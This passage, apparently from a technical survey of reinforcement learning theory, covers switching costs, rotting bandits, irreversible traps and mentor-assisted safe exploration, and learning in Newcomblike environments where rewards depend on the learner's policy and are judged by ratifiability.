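Blocking is close to the best possible. A penalty for switching arms is the simplest case of bounded memory, since the reward then depends only on the current and previous actions. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains why this penalty is so damaging. If the rewards of both arms rise and fall together, with one arm always slightly ahead, a learner that stays on one arm sees only the shared movement, so it has to switch to compare them. Over a million rounds, with a penalty of 1 per switch and a gap of 0.01 between the arms, it needs on the order of 10,000 switches to find the better arm. It therefore loses about 10,000 in penalties if it finds the better arm, and about as much in missed reward if it doesn't. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves a lower bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors,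 for rewards limited to a fixed range.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact rate for switching fees with rewards fixed in advance. In runs that are long compared with the number of arms, it is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}$$

up to a constant factor, so playing one arm throughout each block is slightly wasteful. Gan's learner switches between two arms at a random moment within a block and gives most weight to rewards close to the switch, when the shared movement has had little time to change. It also makes short "detours" to another arm, which are more likely after poor rewards. For two arms and a million rounds, the logarithm reduces the rate by a factor of between five and six, although the unknown constants could cancel this gain.

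Other work replaces or adds to the limit on memory. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the adversary remember everything, as long as its reactions to the learner's past add up to no more than the order of √*T*. In Markov games, where two players' actions also move them between states, learning can take an impractical amount of data even if the opponent has no memory, because the opponent may change how it responds over time. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows this, and therefore assumes a fixed response rule as well as limited memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes a fixed response rule, for games in which players see only part of the state.

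### Arms that wear out

In a rotting bandit, an arm loses value as the learner pulls it and keeps its value otherwise. For example, viewers tire of a film that a website keeps recommending, and patients develop tolerance to a drug.

If the learner knew each arm's next reward, it could maximize its total reward by always picking the highest. Suppose successive pulls of one arm give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and those of another give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. In three rounds, a greedy learner collects 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three largest rewards available. Because no arm improves, it never has to accept a low reward now to reach a higher one later.

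A learner that doesn't know the rewards must avoid averaging in an arm's older, higher rewards, but its task is otherwise surprisingly easy. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2024) report in *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* that earlier methods by Seznec and colleagues achieve regret on the order of √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors, which is no worse than for fixed rewards. A rotting arm changes only when the learner pulls it, whereas under ordinary drift a neglected arm can change without the learner noticing. Old estimates of neglected rotting arms therefore stay valid, and the learner sees every decline as it happens.

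This advantage disappears when there are too many arms to try. Kim and colleagues study an unlimited supply of new arms, with an adversary that may reduce an arm's value after each pull. Their learner keeps pulling one arm and averages its rewards over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, adding a margin for noise to each average. When any of these totals falls below a threshold close to 1, the learner discards the arm for good and takes a new one. As with MASTER's copies, the short windows catch large changes and the long ones small changes. With a threshold of 0.99 and a run of a million rounds, an arm whose mean reward stays at 0.5 would typically last about a thousand pulls.

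If the initial values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the total decline is at most *V*, the best achievable regret is on the order of the larger of *V*^1/3^*T*^2/3^ and √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on *V* and *T* is the same as under ordinary drift. When good arms are more common than in an even spread, the regret of the best known method does not yet match the lower bound.

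Real problems can combine wear with drift. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that greedy choice can fail when one arm declines with use and another declines with time, even if the learner knows the current rewards. In a constructed example with a million rounds, arm 1 gives a reward of 0.6 per pull but may wear out completely after 500,000 pulls. Arm 2 gives 0.5 per pull for the first 500,000 rounds and 0 afterwards.

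| First half | Total if arm 1 wears out | Total if arm 1 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Arm 2 | 550,000 | 550,000 |

If arm 1 is going to wear out, the learner should save it for the second half, but it can't learn this in the first half without using the arm up. It can limit its loss by dividing the first half between the arms. Even then, it loses at least about 42,000 in one of the two cases, and this loss is proportional to the length of the run.

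*Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) covers a range of intermediate cases with a network that determines which arms change when the learner pulls a given arm. Arms that improve with use are much harder for the learner to handle than arms that decline, even without noise. For example, a beginner may sound equally bad on the violin and the piano for the first hundred hours on each, and only further practice would show which instrument suits them.

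### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the opening example, a bad choice lowers the learner's rewards for only a few rounds, because arm A recovers. Damage is permanent when an arm wears out, and some mistakes eliminate every later reward. The convergence theorem for Markov decision processes excludes such mistakes by requiring the states to communicate, which means the learner can always get back to a state it has left.

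*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows what happens without this assumption. In one possible world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 each round, while action *b* leads to a state where every action gives 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. A learner with no prior information must do badly in at least one of these worlds, because it can learn which action leads to the trap only by taking one of them.

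Exploration makes this worse. Suppose the learner starts with the safe action and follows epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/*t*. A single random pick of the fatal action loses everything, and the probability of having avoided one is 1.8 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 0.06 per cent after a million. Infinite exploration lets a bandit learner recover from an unlucky start, but here it guarantees that the learner eventually picks the fatal action.

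Kosoy notes that most known guarantees assume either that there are no traps or that the learner can start afresh after each episode. Starting afresh is possible for a chess program that has lost a game, but not for a spacecraft that has crashed.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, ask how easy it must be to recover from mistakes in an environment for learning to succeed. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward remains achievable after any finite series of mistakes. Their stronger condition, value-stability, also requires fast recovery. If a learner makes *k* poor moves and then discovers how the environment works, it must be able to catch up with a learner that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than *k*.

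Suppose a learner moves one room per round along a long corridor of rooms, and only the first room gives a reward. After walking 1,000 rooms away, the learner needs 1,000 rounds to return. The corridor is recoverable but not value-stable. It would be value-stable if every room had a door straight back to the first.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any list of value-stable environments, even an infinite one, some learner achieves the best possible average reward in all of them. Roughly, the learner acts as if the first environment on the list were the true one and occasionally tests another in which it could earn a higher average. It removes an environment from the list when the rewards it receives are inconsistent with that environment. Because the learner recovers quickly from these tests, the reward lost to them, averaged over the whole run, shrinks to zero. For environments that are only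 recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove that a learner can repeatedly come close to the best average, but not that it can stay there.

They also show why slow recovery is a problem. Suppose action *a* always gives a reward of 1. Action *b* gives 0, unless the learner has played it more times in a row than it has played *a* in total, in which case it may give 2. After 1,000 plays of *a*, testing *b* takes 1,001 rounds without reward and cuts the learner's average to about one half. If the test fails, *b* might still give 2 after more plays of *a*, but the learner would need a longer test to find out. Repeated tests keep halving the learner's average, but a learner that stops testing may never get the higher reward.

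Every finite Markov decision process in which each state can be reached from every other is value-stable, as are many environments with infinitely many states. For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only the average reward still achievable after the worst possible mistakes, which is zero in Kosoy's example.

### A learner that tries everything

Some theorists have therefore studied weaker guarantees. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the expected value of its future rewards approaches the best value achievable from its present position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two values, averaged over time, approaches zero. Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while. Leike and colleagues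 proved in 2016 that this method is weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the stronger standard if it gives little weight to rewards in the distant future.

An agent in a trap satisfies both definitions, because it can no longer do any better. Asymptotic optimality therefore implies a good average reward over the whole run only if the environment lets the agent recover from what it did while learning.

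Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this modest standard is dangerous. With probability one, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent acting in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself, though they note that the word would not fit a chess program.

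The proof relies on the agent's inability to rule out worlds that fit its experience. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent tries a certain series of actions 50 times and never again. Its experience is equally consistent with a world where the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate that world, so an asymptotically optimal agent would have to do well there too, which requires making the 51st attempt. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so the agent can never stop trying. If each attempt carries a 0.1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

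The theorem has three main conditions:

- The agent's guarantee must cover every computable environment.
- In the true environment, no course of action may lead to near-maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption. The asymptotically optimal agents they review face the same fate even without it.
- "Accessible" means that the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation from which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, this situation must make up a lasting share of all rounds.

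The theorem does not limit how long the harm can take to occur, so an agent with a finite working life might finish its job unharmed. The theorem also does not cover an ordinary epsilon-greedy learner, because such a learner is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. With ε = 1/*t*, for example, it may miss a feature that is visible only at increasingly long intervals. Its random exploration still leads it into accessible traps, as in Kosoy's example.

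An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent's prior probability that the switch never happens is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at about 1 per cent, and it never tries again. It may miss a better reward for ever, but that seems reasonable for an agent that might meet traps.

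### Letting a mentor explore

A learner can also leave exploration to a mentor who already knows which mistakes are fatal. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which normally takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs but sometimes lets the mentor act instead. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and may get more.

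They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that imposed a penalty of 30 per step for ever. The mentor knew where all the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Because the mentor's knowledge of the traps was perfect, the test does not show how Mentee would perform with a mentor who is sometimes wrong about danger.

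Mentee's guarantee concerns its reward, and only its exploration is safe. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still fall into a trap if they are wrong about a situation it has not seen. The exact version also needs more computation than any real machine could perform. A mentor who can recognise every dangerous action would do better to veto those actions and let the learner explore the rest. But Cohen and colleagues argue that mentors often avoid a complicated danger only because they would never think of the actions that lead to it, and they might not recognise those actions as dangerous if the learner proposed them.

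Kosoy's learner also uses an adviser, with a bound on how often it must ask. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. In the two-world example, one delegation is enough because if the adviser takes action *a*, then *a* must be safe, and the learner can repeat it from then on.

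If the learner plans over a horizon of *H* rounds, its total regret grows like *H*^3/4^ and the number of delegations like *H*^1/4^. For a horizon of a million rounds, these factors are about 32,000 and 32. But the regret bound also contains large factors that depend on the problem. With ten hypotheses, four actions, an adviser who takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, and ordinary mistakes that each lose about ten rounds of reward, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 350 million rounds, even if its unspecified constant is 1. The designer must also fix the horizon in advance, and the true environment must be among the hypotheses.

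Later work extends this approach to environments with infinitely many states. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the learner never sees a reward and tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The product reflects how small risks accumulate over many rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that both regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even when some mistakes are permanent.

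In both papers, the learner can apply what it learned from the mentor in one situation to similar ones. The 2024 paper assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as good as asking again, so the learner can stop asking once it has seen enough situations like the current one. If two situations that look alike could call for opposite actions, as in Kosoy's two worlds, the learner would have to keep asking or risk taking the wrong action.

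## What if rewards depend on the learner's policy?

Rewards can depend on what the learner would probably do, as well as on what it has already done, as in the last section. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving probably does better because it prevents accidents and makes trips only a little longer. But if a manufacturer sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn what to expect and cut in front of them. Careful trips then take much longer than they did when the style was random, and part of the safety benefit disappears.

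Adding the history to the state does not solve this problem. Two cars with identical records can have different policies, and people who have read about the cars will treat them differently.

A Newcomblike decision process is a Markov decision process in which the reward and the next state can depend on the learner's policy as well as on the state and the action. The value *q*~π~(*s*, *a*) is the true long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s* when the learner follows policy π and everyone else responds to π. It exists even for actions that π never takes. In the single-state problems below, it is the action's average reward, *q*~π~(*a*).

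Bell and colleagues mostly study continuous processes, where a small change in the policy causes only a small change in rewards and transition probabilities. They think many real cases are like this. An outsider usually has to estimate the learner's probabilities from samples of its behaviour, and these estimates change gradually with the policy.

### Newcomb's problem as a bandit

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected the agent to take both. Bell and colleagues turn the problem into a bandit with smaller payoffs.

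| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

Let *p* be the probability with which the learner takes one box. The predictor knows *p* and expects one-boxing with that same probability. One-boxing then pays 10*p* on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10*p*, so two-boxing pays 5 more whatever the policy. But the policy as a whole earns

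$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

which is 10 for a learner that always one-boxes and 5 for one that always two-boxes.

This conflict arises because the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not the outcome of its random draw. In most philosophical versions of the problem, he foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, one-boxing would average 9 and two-boxing 6, whatever the learner's policy. The ordinary convergence theorem would then apply, and a GLIE learner would end up one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports simulations in which epsilon-greedy learners facing a predictor of fixed accuracy learned the action with the highest expected utility.

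### Why a settled policy must be ratifiable

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it uses is among the best available, given that the learner is following this very policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q_\pi(s,a)=\max_b q_\pi(s,b).$$

A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it uses in a state are equally good, even if some unused action is better. Any policy that always takes the same action in each state is therefore weakly ratifiable. In the Newcomb bandit, always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable, but the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

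Bell and colleagues prove that if a GLIE learner's policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. As the policy approaches its limit, the rewards approach those under the limiting policy, by continuity. Since the learner keeps trying every action, its estimates approach the true values *q* for that policy, provided that its step sizes are suitable. If the limiting policy used an action that was worse than another, the estimates would eventually rank that action lower, and the learner would stop choosing it because it is greedy in the limit. The limiting policy therefore cannot use a worse action.

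The proof covers Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. It also covers learners that store their values in a neural network, if the network's estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges. Without infinite exploration, learners' estimates for abandoned actions may stay wrong, and the policy they converge to is guaranteed only to be weakly ratifiable.

Every continuous process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof is short for one state and two actions. If action 1 is at least as good as action 2 when the learner always plays action 1, then always playing action 1 is ratifiable, and the same goes for action 2. If neither policy is ratifiable, the difference between the two actions' average rewards changes sign as the probability of action 1 rises from 0 to 1. By continuity, the actions are equally good at some probability in between, so that mixture is ratifiable.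 For more states and actions, Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a more general result of the same kind.

There can also be several ratifiable policies. In their coordination game, the learner faces an opponent who draws his action from the learner's policy. Both get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing *a* is ratifiable, and so is always choosing *b*, which earns half as much. The third ratifiable policy chooses *a* with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average.

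The loss from settling on a ratifiable policy can be far larger than in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions in which both rewards fall steeply as the learner's probabilities move away from an even split, but the reward for action 1 is always 1 higher than the reward for action 2. The best policy plays action 1 with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy always plays action 1 and earns −24.

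### Newcomb learners that keep switching

The theorem covers only learners whose policy converges, so it does not imply that every learner in the Newcomb bandit ends up earning 5. A rough calculation, which is not in Bell and colleagues' paper, shows that a learner can try two-boxing and then return to one-boxing. An epsilon-greedy learner that uses sample averages and explores less over time might start by mostly one-boxing, with an average reward close to 10. Its first random two-boxing pays 15, so it now prefers two boxes. The predictor responds to the changed policy by leaving the opaque box empty, and two-boxing then pays 5. Two such rounds bring the average for two-boxing down to about 8, so the learner returns to one-boxing by then.

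Later random picks of two-boxing again pay 15 and raise its average, and each leads to roughly one round in which the learner greedily two-boxes and gets 5. These rounds become rarer as the random picks do. The share of rounds in which the learner one-boxes tends to 100 per cent, and the learner's average reward approaches 10, although its policy never stops switching.

A learner that starts by mostly two-boxing settles permanently on two-boxing, because two-boxing earns it a reward of 5 and the box is empty whenever it takes one box at random.

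Simulations of a similar problem mostly ended near the bad outcome. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes environments that run a copy of the learner to determine what it would do in other circumstances. In one called Tempting Button, a button is present in a quarter of rounds. The learner's reward is 1 if it presses the button and -1 if it doesn't. In the remaining rounds, the learner's action doesn't affect its reward, which is -1 if it would have pressed a button had there been one and 1 if it would not.

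Whenever the button is there, pressing it earns 2 more reward than not pressing it. But a learner that always presses averages −0.5 per round, while one that never presses averages +0.5. After 100,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning had averaged −0.45 and a deep Q-network −0.47. A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, had averaged −0.50 and −0.24. Pressing at random half the time would have averaged 0.

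### When the policy cannot settle

An epsilon-greedy learner nearly always takes one action, so it cannot settle on a ratifiable policy that mixes several. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with Death in Damascus, a problem due to Gibbard and Harper. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, who can predict the man's policy, has already decided which city to visit, and the man dies if they are in the same one. In the bandit version, Death picks each city with the same probability as the learner does, and the learner gets 0 if they are in the same city and 10 if they are not. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

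Death is almost certainly in whichever city the epsilon-greedy learner currently favours, while a random visit to the other city earns a reward of 10. The learner therefore keeps switching which city it favours. With exploration rate ε, its average reward is 10ε(1 − ε/2), which is 0.95 when ε = 0.1 and falls towards 0 as exploration fades. With ε = 1/*t* on day *t*, it would collect about 136 in total over a million days, compared with about 5 million if it had kept choosing at random.

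Softmax can mix two actions even at a low temperature, as long as their estimates are almost equal. To choose one action twice as often as another, it needs a difference of only 0.69 times the temperature. Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The ratifiable policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and earns about 6.7, which is again the most any policy can earn. (They changed the payoffs because an even mixture is also what softmax produces at a high temperature, before it has learned anything.)

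The temperature on round *n* was *n*^−α^, so a larger α meant faster cooling. After 5,000 rounds, the temperature was 0.08 for α = 0.3 and 0.014 for α = 0.5. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 at that point. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably when cooling was slow enough. The curve of success rates has a kink at α = 0.5. It appeared every time, and they do not believe it is an artefact.

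A cut-off of 5.5 separates the mixed policy from always going to Aleppo, where the estimate would approach 5. A learner that reduces its exploration too fast can end up always going to Aleppo. If its early visits to Damascus gave low rewards, it may stop going there and never find out that Damascus would now give a reward of 10.

Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues constructed for this purpose, there are three actions with average rewards

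$$q_\pi(a_i)=\pi(a_{i+1})+8788\,\pi(a_i)\prod_{j=1}^{3}\Big(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\Big),$$

where *a*~4~ means *a*~1~, and the second term counts only if every action has a probability of at least 1/4. The only strongly ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of 1/3. It earns about 2.03, the most any policy can earn. Close to this policy, the second term dominates, so an action that is slightly more likely than the others also pays slightly more. The learner then chooses it more often still, and the policy drifts away from the even mixture.

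Once some action's probability drops below 1/4, the second term vanishes and each action's reward is the probability of the next action in the cycle. No policy then earns more than 1/3. When the learner mostly plays *a*~3~, *a*~2~ has the highest reward. Once it mostly plays *a*~2~, *a*~1~ does, and then *a*~3~ again.

Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that explores infinitely often almost surely never converges in this problem. The proof assumes equal step sizes for all actions and a policy that becomes increasingly sensitive to small differences between estimates. Softmax meets the second condition whenever its temperature falls to zero.

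### How often each action gets chosen

A learner whose policy keeps changing may still take each action in a stable share of rounds. In Death in Damascus, the sample-average learner ends up spending about half its days in each city. The best policy also splits its days evenly, but it earns 5 because Death can't tell on any given day which city is more likely.

For bandit learners that become greedy, Bell and colleagues prove three conditions that any limiting frequencies must meet:

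- All actions with a positive long-run share must pay the same when the learner plays them all the time. Always Damascus and always Aleppo both pay 0, so the learner can divide its days between them. Always one-boxing pays 10 and always two-boxing pays 5, so at most one of these can keep a positive share.
- If several actions have a positive share, then while the learner is playing any one of them, another action must look at least as good. Otherwise the learner would never leave it.
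- Suppose the learner tries an action infinitely often, but in a share of rounds that tends to zero, and almost always while mainly playing one of the regular actions. Then the rare action must look no better than the regular ones in at least one of those situations, or it must pay less than they do once the learner plays it all the time.

The persistent one-boxer described above meets the last condition in the second way, because two-boxing gives a reward of 15 if the learner does it rarely but only 5 if it does it habitually.

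Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that action frequencies settle. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent picks each action with the same probability as the learner, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper starts to look best. The learner then moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that neither a slow-cooling softmax learner's policy nor an epsilon-greedy learner's action frequencies converge in this game.

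The evidence is five simulated runs of each learner, both using sample averages. The softmax learner had a temperature of 1/log *t*. The epsilon-greedy learner had ε fixed at 0.01, and it took longer and longer to go round the cycle, as expected from belief inertia.

Failing to converge doesn't hurt the learner here. The only strongly ratifiable policy plays each action a third of the time and earns −3 per round. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 loses less than 0.1 per round, because at any moment both players nearly always choose the same action and draw. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a learner whose opponent knows its policy does best by mixing evenly, and some value-based learners find this policy.

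### Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

Philosophers discussed ratifiability long before anyone applied it to learning. In their version, a decision is rational only if the chosen act has the highest expected utility given that one has decided on it. They still disagree about whether rationality requires this.

One argument in favour resembles the simplest argument for two-boxing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* traces that argument to a principle called Could-Have-Done-Better, which forbids an act if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. Similarly, a policy of one-boxing is unratifiable because anyone following it can see that taking both boxes would pay more.

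But Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. Causal decision theory, which recommends two-boxing, appears to violate the principle for sequences. In the Newcomb bandit, for example, a learner that two-boxes for 1,000 rounds takes the better-paying action every time and finishes with 5,000, when a different series of choices would have earned 10,000.

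Defenders of two-boxing can reply that choosing a policy and choosing an act are different decisions. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, hardly anyone disputes that an agent should commit to one-boxing if it can do so before the prediction. The dispute is about what to do afterwards. In a Newcomblike decision process, the predictor responds to the policy in every round, so a learner that can still change its policy is in much the same position as an agent that can commit in advance.

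Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best news about the outcome, and is usually taken to favour one-boxing. According to its "tickle" defence, an agent that examines its own beliefs and desires can already tell what it is inclined to do, so the act provides no further evidence about the prediction. Evidential theory would then recommend two-boxing as well. Huttegger defends a modest version of this idea in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, using models in which deliberation unfolds over time. Similarly, given a value-based learner's settled policy, the action it happens to draw provides no further evidence about what the predictor expected.

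As a guide to what a learner will earn, ratifiability has a mixed record.

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policy | Earns | Best policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Always two boxes | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Even mixture | 5 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo 2/3 of the time | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Coordination game | Always *a*, always *b*, or *a* 1/3 of the time | 2, 1 or 0.67 | 2 |
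| Repellor Problem | Even mixture | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Even mixture | −3 | 0 |
| Two actions, steep penalty for uneven mixing | Always action 1 | −24 | 0.5 |

Ratifiability serves the learner well in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bell and colleagues note that if the opponent sees the learner's policy and responds as well as possible, a policy can be ratifiable only if it gives the learner the highest guaranteed payoff. When the opponent copies the learner's policy in a symmetric game, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them, and these equilibria can be bad for both players.

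### Learning the value of whole policies

An obvious fix is to estimate the reward for each policy instead of each action. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that an agent facing a series of Newcomb-like problems behaves as evidential decision theory recommends if it repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Bell and colleagues' learners also repeat what has been highly rewarded, but they can settle on two-boxing. The difference is that Oesterheld's agent attributes rewards to what it chooses, whereas their learners choose a policy and attribute rewards to the actions drawn from it.

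In the Newcomb bandit, a learner could treat five values of *p* as five arms.

| Probability of one-boxing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

These averages don't change, so a GLIE learner finds the best arm, as it does in an ordinary bandit.

However, the predictor must respond to the particular policy the learner is trying. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin each round to choose between always one-boxing and always two-boxing, and the predictor knows only that the coin is fair. Both policies then face the same prediction, and two-boxing again yields 5 more. To prevent this, the learner can keep to one policy long enough for others to notice and respond, much as it played one action per block in the last section. For the self-driving car, this could mean that a whole fleet drives carefully for months before the company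 learns how much reward careful driving brings.

The number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 policies for one state and more than 10^18^ for ten.

A learner doesn't have to try every policy if it can predict the reward of a new one from those it has tried. A policy evaluation network is a neural network that estimates a policy's expected reward from a description of the policy. From rewards of 6 at *p* = 0.2 and 8 at *p* = 0.6, a straight-line fit would correctly predict 10 at *p* = 1, though such a guess could easily be wrong if the predictor reacted less regularly. Bell and colleagues report that researchers have developed these networks for problems without Newcomblike features. In principle the method avoids the failures of ordinary Q-values, but nobody yet knows how practical it is.

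The same choice between actions and policies arises in performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts, like a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a road it predicted would be empty. A rule is stable if it is the best response to the conditions it creates, and optimal if no other rule does better when each is judged under the conditions it creates. In the Newcomb bandit, always two-boxing is stable and always one-boxing is optimal. Repeatedly adjusting a rule to the latest data can lead to a stable rule, but that rule may not be optimal.

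Performative feedback makes the optimum easier to find, because the learner observes how others reacted as well as what it earned. Suppose it sees each prediction and knows that changing *p*, its probability of one-boxing, changes the predictor's rate of expecting one-boxing by no more than the same amount. It first two-boxes for a while and sees that the predictor never expects one-boxing. At any other *p*, then, the predictor expects one-boxing at most a share *p* of the time, and the policy earns at most 5 + 5*p*. The learner then always one-boxes, earns 10, and knows that no other policy can do better, provided the assumed limit on the predictor's reaction is correct. If it saw only its rewards, and knew only that they change by at most 15 times the change in *p*, it could not rule out that one-boxing half the time earns 12.5.

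The way a designer calculates rewards can determine which action the learner prefers. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the original payoffs and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer scores the agent on the money it visibly made, the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory. But if the overseer sees only the action and scores it by the expected money given that action, one-boxing scores $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent takes one box whichever decision theory it follows. An overseer who treats the contents of the box as independent of the action will score two-boxing $1,000 higher.

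Oesterheld does not consider learning and assumes that the agent already has a model of the world. A learner rewarded with such scores would face fixed rewards, so the ordinary convergence theorem would apply. But the overseer would have to know how accurate the predictor is, and any mistake about that would carry over to the learner.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses among whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may all be inaccurate. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and maximises its average reward across those worlds. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of these probabilities open, and it then judges a policy by its expected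 reward in the worst world it considers possible.

Their agent calculates this worst-case value for each policy on a finite list, picks the best policy and draws an action from it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy, which one-boxes with probability *p*, and expects one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α. This probability equals *p* when α = 1, and the predictor guesses at random when α = 0.5. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 costs the agent $1 from the transparent box and adds an expected 10(2α − 1) dollars from the opaque one, so one-boxing is best if α is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus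 and in the coordination game.

They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so, as they say, it had nothing to learn. The worst case also played no part, since the agent was uncertain only about chance events. An ordinary agent that calculated each policy's expected reward with the same formula would have made the same choices.

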